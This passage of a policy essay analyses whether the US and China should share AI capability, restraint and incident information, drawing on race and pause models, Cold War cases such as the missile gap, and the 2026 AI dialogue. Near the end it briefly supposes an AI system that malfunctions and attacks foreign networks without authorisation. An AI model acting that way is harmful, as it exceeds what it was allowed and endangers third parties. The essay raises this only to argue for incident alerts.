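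In the model, a laboratory can also damage its own credibility by disclosing only the most frightening evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and a test raises an alarm 50% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. If the laboratory runs one test that both sides agreed on beforehand, an alarm raises the rival's estimate to 71%. If the laboratory is known to run 20 such tests and publish only an alarming result, the estimate rises to just 28%, because 20 tests will usually produce at least one false alarm. The laboratory could avoid this by publishing all 20 results, but that would reveal more about its AI model.

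A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. But a rival with AI good enough to reproduce a dangerous result is also close behind in the race. In Ding's model of safety warnings, the rival already believes the evidence, and the danger is that it speeds up. A warning credible enough to have an effect may therefore reach the competitor best placed to exploit it. Independent testers trusted by both sides might ease the problem if they could confirm a danger without revealing how to reproduce it.

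### Proving that a project has stopped

Evidence of restraint raises different problems, because each side may want to see the other stop before it stops too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms and suggest that their results may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's improves. As long as either firm keeps developing, there is a constant risk of a disaster that ruins both. The risk ends once both have stopped, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each would like to stop if it knew that the other would too.

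In their numerical example, continued development leads to disaster after one period on average. Stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current profits, racing until disaster about 1.2 times, and stopping while the rival carries on forever about 0.7 times. A firm that stops first hopes its rival will notice and follow, but until that happens it falls behind and is still exposed to the disaster.

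If a stop takes more than 15 periods to notice on average, stopping first isn't worthwhile against a rival that races until it sees proof. Both firms may then race forever, each because the other does, though they could still stop immediately if both expected it. With faster detection, a race between firms that trust each other's good sense always ends. Fifteen periods is a long time when disaster takes only one, so even poor monitoring would be enough in this example. If the risk of disaster were 40% lower, the limit would fall to seven periods.

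Distrust makes monitoring more complicated. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. They could still agree to stop on the same day, but each would be tempted to carry on in secret until it had proof that the other had stopped. If the rival never stops, a firm that waited has avoided giving up alone. If the rival did stop, the firm has lost only what the wait cost. Faster detection makes the wait shorter and so increases the temptation. But it also means that a firm that goes first gets a response sooner. Their formulas give these results:

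| Average time to notice a stop | Value of waiting for proof, if the rival has stopped | Value of stopping first, if the rival will follow | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 periods | 4.4 | 2.4 | The firms may stop together, or race forever |
| 1 period | 6.9 | 4.7 | They always race forever |
| 0.1 periods | 9.5 | 8.9 | Stopping first can pay, and two willing firms race forever at most 39% of the time |

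Shortening detection from 3.3 periods to one therefore removes the only chance of stopping, and shortening it further creates a new chance. This reversal happens only within a limited range of distrust, which in the example covers firms that put the chance of a willing rival between about 7% and 12%. With the lower risk of disaster, the range is about 34% to 42%, which seems closer to how Washington and Beijing might see each other. Nobody knows the real figures, but a modest improvement in monitoring could fail to help even if it worked perfectly.

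Governments might reduce the temptation by stopping in small steps, as Jervis recommended for other exchanges. They can also restart a training run, which the firms in this model can't do. Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allows firms to slow down, pause and resume, but each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases an AI model. The longer a new AI model stays hidden, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival responds.

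The firms can tolerate more secrecy when the race is more dangerous. Suppose safety research advances at half the top speed of development, the discount rate is 0.2, and a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with its own progress and shrink at 0.4 with its rival's. If outrunning safety research carries a disaster risk of 0.1 per period, the firms can sustain restraint only if models stay hidden for less than about 1.7 periods. At a risk of 0.2 the limit is about 6.9 periods, and at 0.25 or above they can sustain restraint however long models stay hidden. Convincing a rival that the danger is real may therefore partly substitute for inspection.

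Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to report on AI models before release. Faster disclosure never hurts in this second model, but the model leaves out rivals that would never agree to stop, and they are the main reason to wait for proof. For governments, an evaluator inside a rival's leading laboratory would also be close to the secrets the laboratory most wants to protect.

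### Why evidence of a pause has to improve over time

The proof that satisfies a rival in the first month of a pause may not satisfy it two years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and less remains to be learned as the gap closes.

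If both sides pause, the gap between their best AI systems stays the same. But the model assumes that they keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that secretly broke the agreement at the start of the pause would catch up in 12 months. If it broke the agreement after a year, it would catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months. The leader therefore has less and less time to discover a breach and respond, even though nothing visible has changed.

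Gan then asks how much monitoring each side would pay for. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country caught in time ends up in an open race, so cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught reaches about 32%. Achieving that chance takes more than twice as much monitoring after two years as it did at the start. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, there would be no agreement at all.

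These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the response time will shrink as long as computing power keeps growing. A pause that also limited new chips would last longer. But Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman stress. If inspections also made data centres easier to attack, the total burden could easily be double. A government that feared for its survival would probably not accept a 32% chance of catching secret advances, since 68% of them would succeed.

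The problem is worse when the rivals are nearly equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up 4.4 months after the start, too soon for any agreement at the original cost of monitoring. A rival that learns it is only a few months behind may have less reason to attack, but each side would also need better evidence of the other's restraint.

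The deterrent also depends on the leader's willingness to start racing again if it catches the follower cheating. In Gan's scenario where an open race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first prefer to stay paused even then, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research has made a race less deadly. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, by contrast, greater danger makes restraint easier, because a cheater gains profits but also suffers the disaster it causes. Gan's cheater stands to gain strategic control as well. Shared fear of AI may therefore do less to restrain a government that expects to rule the world than a company that expects higher profits.

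*The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain that could work without perfect monitoring. The follower gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader's discoveries in others. If the leader stops sharing, the follower can resume racing, so the leader can't break its promise without consequence. When the prize for being first is large, though, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small. The leader would also have to choose carefully which discoveries to share, because any that helped the follower train models faster would leave less time to catch it cheating.

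## What earlier rivalries and bargaining experiments show

Governments misjudged their rivals' weapons several times in the twentieth century and later found out the truth. Historians now know a good deal about what those governments learned, how they learned it and what they did next. These cases are harder to interpret than the models because most have more than one plausible explanation, but they involve real governments with a great deal to lose.

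### The race against a German bomb

The United States began building an atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the Allies knew little about what German scientists had done since. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the project shrank to small-scale research. Einstein later expressed regret, saying that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb" (quoted in Emery-Xu and colleagues).

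They think the same fear helps to explain why the Americans accepted the risk that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which worried the physicist Edward Teller. Calculations made ignition look very unlikely, but some of the scientists went on worrying until the first test in July 1945. Uncertainty about Germany can't explain that test, because Germany had surrendered in May, and papers that Allied scientists found in Strasbourg in November 1944 had shown that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project when he heard that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Nearly everyone else carried on, and the government now wanted the bomb for the war against Japan.

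The same news might have had more effect in 1942, before the United States had built its uranium and plutonium factories. By 1944 the project was using 0.4% of the country's economic output. But the Allies would have suspected a trick if Germany itself had announced in the middle of the war that it had stopped work on a bomb, and they could not have sent inspectors to check.

American attempts to keep fission research secret alerted a Soviet physicist to its importance. In 1939 and 1940, physicists in several countries were still publishing their results, and estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. The Americans stopped publishing as a bomb began to look feasible. In 1942, Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on fission had disappeared from American journals, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. An AI laboratory that suddenly stopped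 publishing on some subject could alarm a rival in the same way.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union truthfully announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Premier Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, but this was a bluff. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead.

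In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, Bird and Bird describe how American agencies reached widely different estimates from very little evidence. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a big missile budget, gave the highest estimates. The table combines these estimates with later ones from papers published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

| Source of the estimate | Date | Soviet ICBM strength in 1961 |
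|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | 1960 | About 200 |
| US Army and Navy | 1960 | About 50 |
| Agencies' joint estimate | June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Agencies' joint estimate | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| US Air Force, dissenting | September 1961 | About 50 |

Emery-Xu and colleagues put the actual number of Soviet missiles in 1961 at four, compared with about 40 American missiles. Bird and Bird think the United States was probably ahead as early as 1959.

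The mistake was dangerous because American bombers were concentrated at a limited number of bases. Under the most alarming projection in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* of 1960, the Soviet Union would be able to severely damage most of those bases in its first salvo by about mid-1961. A government that believed this had reason to launch its bombers early in a crisis.

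Analysts struggled to correct the error because showing that missiles were absent would have taken photographs of every likely missile site. American U-2 spy planes had covered the test ranges and little else, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months, partly because of Soviet complaints. The first fully successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing.

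Even then, the evidence was incomplete. The joint estimate of September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), rested on good coverage of just over half the areas where missiles were most likely to be. The Air Force saw the same pictures and still believed the force was two to five times as large as the joint estimate. It predicted about 250 launchers by mid-1963, while the other agencies predicted 75 to 125. A later estimate published by the Office of the Historian put the number at 105 to 120 in October 1963, so the other agencies' prediction had been about right.

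The correction did not stop the American build-up. *Defense*, a Time article on Robert McNamara's first weeks as defence secretary, reports that he told journalists in February 1961 that he saw no danger from a missile gap, while his department was speeding up the Polaris missile submarines. The United States had deployed 1,054 ICBMs by 1967. This was partly reasonable, because the September estimate still predicted that Soviet leaders would want several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. But by then the missiles also had supporters in Congress, industry and the armed forces whose support did not depend on a Soviet lead.

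The news had a different effect on Moscow. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, described American nuclear superiority in a speech, and Khrushchev learned from it that his bluff had failed. The following year he sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, but many historians think he also wanted a quick way to make up for the weakness the United States had just exposed. The Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe from Soviet soil but had to be based much closer to reach the United States.

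The misperception argument explains the first part of this case well. The United States had feared missiles that did not exist, and good evidence removed the fear. But the same evidence publicly exposed the Soviet Union as the weaker side, and the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous of the Cold War, came a year later. If an American government learned that China's AI was much weaker than it had feared, it might do less harm by not saying so publicly.

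### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear it, so nobody had to rely on Moscow's claim to have launched it. The American government already knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme, but Eisenhower had given little priority to beating it. After Sputnik, the United States hurried to catch up. A Vanguard rocket exploded on the launch pad in December, and another rocket put the first American satellite into orbit at the end of January 1958.

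According to Bird and Bird, Sputnik and the Soviet ICBM test started or sped up about a dozen American nuclear weapons programmes at once, and also led to new science courses and financial aid for students. This is the clearest historical case of accurate news about a close rival speeding up a race.

Sputnik also misled people, though nothing about it was false. The rocket that launched it was a version of the first Soviet ICBM, which was powerful but so cumbersome that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational site. Americans correctly concluded that Soviet engineers could build such a rocket, but many also wrongly concluded that a large force would follow. News of a spectacular AI result could cause the same mistake if a rival assumed that the developer's armed forces were already using the system.

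The launch of Sputnik had one unplanned calming effect. The satellite passed over many countries, including the United States, without their permission, which made it harder for Moscow to object when American satellites flew over the Soviet Union. Within four years, images from those satellites had shown that the missile gap did not exist.

### Testing the race model on four cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their race model with four cases, including the missile race and the space race. For each case, they give the risk they think the trailing country accepted.

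| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear programme: low | The ICBM race: high |
| Public information | The space race: high | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low |

The pattern matches the model's prediction that openness makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer. But only the space race fits the model well, and even there the danger was small. An exploding rocket harmed the country that launched it, while the disaster in the model harms everyone.

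In the ICBM race, the United States thought it was behind but was probably ahead. It responded mainly by building more missiles, which is different from skipping safety checks on a new invention. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have taken such a risky course if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. But Soviet leaders couldn't do that, because their claims about mass production were false. If they had built hundreds of missiles and proved it, the Americans would more likely have hurried than given up.

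South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990. The superpowers were decades ahead and had no need to compete with it, so it is odd to describe this as a race with a small gap. The program was also only partly secret. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the Soviet Union told the United States. American satellites confirmed the report, and foreign pressure led South Africa to abandon the site. The two rivals could share this information safely because it concerned a third country and the Americans could check it for themselves.

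Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably had better reasons for not building bombs than the size of the gap. Many relied on American or Soviet protection, and the treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear power. Emery-Xu and colleagues also mention Argentina and Brazil as countries that could have built nuclear weapons but chose not to race. Neither joined the treaty until the 1990s, and their case is more interesting as a rivalry between two neighbours at a similar technical level.

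In 1983 Argentina told Brazil privately that it had learned to enrich uranium, and then announced it to the world. Brazil did the same for Argentina in 1987, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Learning that they were nearly level did not start a race to build the bomb. Relations had already been improving, and military rule had ended in both countries by 1985, so openness was partly a result of trust. This outcome is consistent with the race model when enmity is low. Washington and Beijing are much more hostile to each other, so they would be unwise to expect the same result.

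### Agreements about accidents

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev resorted to broadcasting some of his replies on the radio. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline.

Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a serious crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off from a carrier to help it. Washington told Moscow over the hotline why the aircraft were in the air, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war. The message was believable because Soviet forces could soon check it, and they could see that the aircraft attacked nobody. It also revealed nothing about American strength that Moscow did not already know.

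The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 because their naval ships and aircraft had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. Each side promised to signal its manoeuvres, to warn of exercises that could endanger shipping, and not to simulate attacks on the other's ships. They also agreed to exchange information about collisions. Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts broke down.

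No one can know how many wars these agreements prevented, but they gave both governments a way to distinguish accidents from attacks, and neither abandoned them when relations were bad. The naval agreement did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in 1988, after the Americans entered waters claimed by the Soviet Union. It also did not cover submerged submarines, whose positions both navies were determined to hide. An AI agreement might have the same weakness if governments reported faults in ordinary systems but exempted secret military ones, where an accident could be most dangerous.

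### Spy satellites and serious disputes

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, studied pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010 to see whether owning reconnaissance satellites, the technology that had disproved the missile gap, affected the chance of a military dispute with many deaths. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or its target had satellites, and especially when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they add that the protection against attack remained after they allowed for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

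They think satellites work mainly by making surprise attacks difficult. An army preparing an invasion has to move vehicles and supplies, and its leaders know that others can see this. Most spying becomes useless once the target discovers it, because the target can change the locks or arrest the spy. A country can do much less about a satellite, even when it knows when the satellite will pass overhead. Governments can therefore be fairly open about what they see, and each can plan assuming the other is watching.

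The results support transparency, but countries that own satellites are unusual. The United States and the Soviet Union built their first satellites while building huge nuclear arsenals, which could explain much of their caution. So few countries have had either satellites or nuclear weapons that it is hard to separate their effects statistically. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, uses historical evidence to argue that satellites steadied the superpowers' rivalry. This evidence makes it more plausible that satellites helped, but does not settle how much of the peace was due to them.

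Satellites can also help an attacker. *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes* describes how France refused to sell Iraq satellite pictures after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, which left the United States as the only side with good images of the battlefield. This helped it win the 1991 war.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the obvious counterexample. Shortly before it, Early and Gartzke wrote on the website Good Authority that the size of the force Russia would need without surprise could make President Putin hesitate. He invaded anyway, even though the world could see the build-up. In a later article for 360info, they replied that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, as security cameras do when a criminal doesn't care about being filmed. One case can't refute a statistical pattern, but Early and Gartzke had also pointed out before the invasion that satellites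 can show what an army is doing without showing why. Many observers who saw the Russian build-up thought Putin was bluffing.

Applied to AI, the study is most informative about armed attack and least informative about racing. Satellites discourage a state from attacking if it hopes to win by surprise. They do much less to discourage a state from racing out of fear of falling behind, and could even add to that fear by showing how quickly its rival's data centres are growing.

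### When outside observers help

Unlike a satellite, which serves its owner, an international body can give both sides the same information. In *Promoting Peace with Information*, Lindley (2005) studied how this worked in five crises handled by the Concert of Europe, the forum that the great powers set up after the Napoleonic Wars, and in four United Nations peacekeeping missions. He traced what each side learned and how it responded, so his findings are judgements about particular cases and do not include a statistical effect size.

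The Concert helped end two of the five crises peacefully, mostly by making threats clearer, and two others led to peaceful standoffs. In late 1814 Russia was occupying Poland, Prussia wanted Saxony, and people in Vienna were talking of war. Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against Russia and Prussia on 3 January 1815. The British foreign secretary told the tsar about it the next day, and Russia made Prussia back down. As in the bargaining model, the weaker side settled once it knew what it would face in a war. Lindley concludes that transparency made power politics work better without replacing it.

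Peacekeepers had mixed results. In Cyprus, Greek and Turkish Cypriots argued about whether building work along the buffer zone was repairing fortifications, which the rules allowed, or improving them, which was banned. Both sides were so suspicious that the UN's reports often failed to reassure them, although the peacekeepers could sometimes use what they knew to make troublemakers stop. On the Golan Heights, Israel and Syria already knew so much about each other that UN inspectors had little to add, and the inspections were too weak to monitor the agreement properly.

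The UN did better in Cambodia, where rumours threatened the 1993 election. Some voters believed the pencils in polling stations contained radio beacons that would transmit their votes to satellites. UN broadcasts and other campaigns helped dispel such fears, and turnout reached 90%. A similar effort in Namibia helped produce a turnout of 96%.

Lindley finds that efforts of this kind work best when people have little information, are not too prejudiced to accept more, and are too weak to obstruct the UN. The United States and China know little about each other's secret AI work, so an outside body would have something to tell them. But they are at least as suspicious as the two sides in Cyprus and far more capable of obstructing an inspector. The successes Lindley describes mostly involved correcting false rumours among the public, whereas a government's fears about a rival laboratory might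 be true.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Because no one can observe how the missile gap would have unfolded with better satellites, researchers also use experiments in which they repeat a bargaining game and change one feature at a time. Tingley used this method in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) to test the commitment problem.

Pairs of students divided a prize worth 1 in each round. One player proposed a division, and the other could accept it or fight. Fighting cost each player a one-time 0.2, and the winner took the whole prize in that round and every later one. The proposer had a 30% chance of winning a fight in the first round but a 70% chance from the second round on. Both players knew this from the start, so the responder was like a declining state deciding whether to attack early.

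Tingley set the chance that the game would continue after each round at 30% in one version and 70% in the other, with 36 students in each. When the game is likely to continue, the responder has more to lose from its later weakness. The payoffs in the table follow from his figures, and the rejection rates come from the second run of the game, when the players had some experience.

| | 30% chance of another round | 70% chance of another round |
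|---|---|---|
| What the responder expects from fighting at once | 0.80 | 2.13 |
| What it expects from accepting the whole prize in round one | 1.07 | 1.56 |
| Predicted behaviour | Accepts any offer above about 0.73 | Always fights |
| Share of first offers rejected | 51% | 63% |

The difference was in the predicted direction but not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). It was clearer when Tingley left out offers of less than half the prize, which players in both versions nearly always rejected. Of the remaining offers, responders rejected 45% in the short game and 61% in the long one (p < 0.05).

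Tingley's experiment supports the idea that people fight over future losses of power. It also qualifies the common view that rivals cooperate better when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Tingley mentions a separate experiment by McBride and Skaperdas that used a different game and also found that a long future had a harmful effect.

But the theory predicts a much larger difference. In the short game, the proposer could have made an offer that a rational responder would accept, yet about half of all first offers failed. In the long game, responders accepted more than a third of the offers they should have refused. Some players may have misunderstood the game, and others may have cared about fairness. A government that relied on the theory to predict a rival's reaction would often be wrong.

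The experiment also did not directly test disclosure, since everyone knew about the power shift. A better test of information sharing would hide the later odds from half of the responders, use a large shift in some games and a small one in others, and compare how often people fought. If the realist argument is right, telling responders the odds would cause more fights when the shift is large and fewer when it is small. The experimenter could also let proposers choose whether to reveal the odds, to see whether responders treat silence as a sign of a large shift.

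### Why the record may mislead

In an experiment, the researcher decides who receives information, whereas governments decide this for themselves and tend to share when relations are already improving. The superpowers agreed on the hotline after the Cuban crisis frightened them both, and they signed the naval agreement at a high point in their relations, one day before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

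Comparing rivals that share information with rivals that don't can be misleading if those on better terms are more likely to share. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals, and sharing has no effect on their risk of a crisis. Relations are improving in 40 pairs, which each have a 5% chance of a crisis, and hostile in the other 60, which each have a 30% chance. If 30 of the improving pairs and six of the hostile pairs share information, about 9% of the pairs that share would have a crisis, compared with 26% of those that don't. Someone comparing the two groups could wrongly conclude that sharing prevents nearly two-thirds of crises.

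Other kinds of selection bias the historical record in different directions. People remember Sputnik because it caused an uproar, while a quiet disclosure that headed off a crisis might leave little trace outside the archives. Early and Gartzke point out that governments adjust to new technology before anyone fights. If both sides can see that a weapon favours one of them, they may settle on terms that reflect this, and the weapon's effect won't appear in the record of wars. The superpowers never fought each other directly, so the Cold War can't show what news would have been enough to start a war between them.

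A further difficulty is that AI is harder to track than missiles, which were unusually easy to learn about once satellites could photograph them. Analysts could recognise launch sites in the field because they looked much like those at the test ranges. In the September 1961 estimate, analysts assumed that even a faster Soviet programme would need about 18 months to bring a site into use. Largely for these reasons, the agencies could forecast Soviet strength almost two years ahead with fair accuracy. A laboratory can copy a finished AI model to thousands of machines in much less time, so an accurate report on a rival's AI could be out of date within months.

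The agreements about accidents depended less on counting weapons, so they may be a better guide for AI. However, naval officers knew when two ships had collided, while a government may not notice at once that one of its AI systems has gone wrong, and it can't warn a rival until it does.

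## What the United States and China tell each other about AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at a summit in California six months earlier. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry. Each government issued a short account afterwards, but neither announced any exchange of information about AI systems. They held no second round before Biden left office.

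The clearest result of that period came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this statement of doctrine, though neither could check that the other followed it. They gave up little by making it, because neither was known to want AI to make such decisions. But a later leader who changed course would have to contradict a public promise.

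President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments, calls the promise of the newly announced channels for dialogue uncertain. One reason for doubt was a White House memo, mentioned in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

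### The September 2026 agreement

The two governments went further in September by setting up an AI dialogue during four days of trade talks in New York and Washington. According to the Chinese government's account, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *Commerce ministry official explains the results of the eighth round of China–US trade talks*, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue and held its first session during the talks. They also agreed to meet again by the end of November and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

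The White House announced the same arrangements after Xi's state visit to Washington that week. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

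However, the ministry treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade negotiations, and the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks might stop just as misunderstandings became more likely. The arrangement also leaves it unclear who speaks for China on AI. Wallstreetcn's *When will the first meeting of the China–US AI dialogue be held?* reports that a journalist asked the foreign ministry on 8 October when the dialogue would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the question to "the competent department".

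The two governments also use different names for what they are discussing. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the White House's wording, and *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese version in English.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or "SI" | Artificial intelligence |
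| Subject of the dialogue | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese texts kept "artificial intelligence". Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the two versions probably describe the same arrangement. But if the term had its usual meaning of AI that far exceeds human abilities, the channel would have no incidents to report today, because no such AI exists yet.

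The difference could still cause misunderstandings. If an ordinary AI program at an American company went wrong and started attacking Chinese networks, Chinese officials would expect a warning, but an American official might think that a channel for "SI" was meant only for the most advanced models. An American message about "progress in SI" could also sound far more alarming in Beijing than its author intended.

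### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). He said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, which aimed partly to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

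Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue held its second session. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a second session or describe an exchange of testing methods. Neither does AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports a television interview that Bessent gave on his return.

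The two accounts also differ on what the leaders agreed. Bessent said both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and called this one of the trip's major achievements. Xinhua reported that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but did not mention military operations or say that Trump agreed. The Lima promise was narrower, but both governments had published it.

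Even as Bessent describes it, the promise would be hard to apply. A human is "involved" whether a commander spends an hour examining each target or an officer approves 500 targets in one minute. The leaders may not have tried to define their terms. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition. Neither government could tell from outside whether the other was keeping the promise, because an attack ordered by a person can look the same as one ordered by a machine.

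Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further limit China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved. The hedging model discussed earlier suggests that cooperation is better evidence of good intentions when it continues under such pressure. But the AI dialogue is part of negotiations that also offer China lower tariffs, so Beijing has a reason to keep attending even if it cares little about AI safety.

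### What the channel leaves out

None of the published terms requires either government to share capability information, such as how good its best models are, how fast they are improving or how much computing power it uses. An official could not use the September texts to find out whether China was three months or a year behind. The terms do not cover restraint information either, so a government that halted a large training run would have no agreed way to show it.

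This makes the agreement less useful than it sounds, but also less risky. It could stop a government from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, but it does not correct an exaggerated fear of a rival's secret project. It also does not reveal when the two sides are close, and that information could speed up a race or provoke sabotage.

Even for incidents, Berkowitz notes, it is unclear which would be serious enough to report and what the notices would contain. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

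The threshold for reporting matters because too many alerts could be as harmful as too few. Suppose 200 minor AI faults and four serious ones affect the other country each year. If a government reports every serious fault and half of the minor ones, about 4% of its alerts concern serious faults, and the officials who receive them may stop paying attention. If it reports only six of the minor faults, the figure rises to 40%, but somebody then has to decide within hours which faults are minor, possibly before engineers understand them.

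The channel may also miss the most dangerous accidents. The planned military memorandum might cover a malfunctioning drone, but the published accounts do not explain how it would work with the AI channel. Two offices might each fail to send a warning because each expected the other to do it.

### Limited sharing and the case against it

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has hosted much of the public discussion about how to make the dialogue work. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a Brookings discussion in October, and Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announces another on 23 November about the dialogue and the incident channel. Before the Geneva meeting, Graham Webster and Ryan Hass argued in a Brookings article that officials should focus on a few subjects where governments could make progress,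 including military AI.

A limited agreement could begin by filling the gaps in the September texts. The two governments could list a few kinds of incident to always report, such as an AI system attacking foreign networks without authorisation. The reporting government could say when the fault began, which foreign systems it might affect, whether it was continuing and whom to call. It would not have to name the model or explain how the fault worked. The other government could check the alert against what its own engineers were seeing, much as Soviet forces could check what Washington told them over the hotline in 1967.

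Bessent's proposal to exchange testing practices goes further, though how much it would reveal depends on what the two sides exchange. They could compare when developers run safety tests, who can stop a release and how they record a failure. Exchanging the tests themselves, especially tests of cyberattack skill, would reveal much more.

Opponents of sharing argue that the United States is ahead, so it would reveal more than it learned, and that China would use any pause or exchange to catch up. The White House memo about stolen AI strengthens this argument, because a government that believes a rival is already taking its secrets is unlikely to want to volunteer more. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent supports the dialogue but also argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous"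 Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks.

These objections are strong against sharing test questions, detailed results or methods that make models more capable, but much weaker against incident alerts. If an American AI system is disrupting Chinese networks, Chinese engineers will probably notice anyway, but without an alert they won't know that nobody ordered it. The United States would also benefit from Chinese alerts whether or not it was ahead. There is a real danger that China would send false alerts to excuse deliberate attacks, but it could make the same excuse in public without a channel, and a channel would at least give American officials somebody to question.

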